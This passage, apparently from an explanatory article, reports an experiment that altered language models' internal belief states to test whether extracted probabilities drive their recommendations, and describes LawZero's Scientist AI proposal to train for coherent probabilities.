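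The researchers then altered the internal states that carried the beliefs. In the copy trained on the program's recommendations, the recommendation changed or stayed the same as the new belief required in 77% of cases, with equal weight given to cases where it should change and cases where it should not. The other copy did so in 52% of cases, close to chance, even though a probe could also read beliefs from its internal states. A probability that researchers can extract from a model may therefore have little effect on what the model does.

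None of these training methods targets the rules that connect the probabilities of different events. Potash's test grew out of a proposal by the organisation LawZero for a system called Scientist AI, which would target them. Training would penalise the system's predictor for inconsistent probabilities among possible explanations of the data. If this succeeded, the training itself would make the model's answers coherent, whether or not it had a coherent distribution beforehand.
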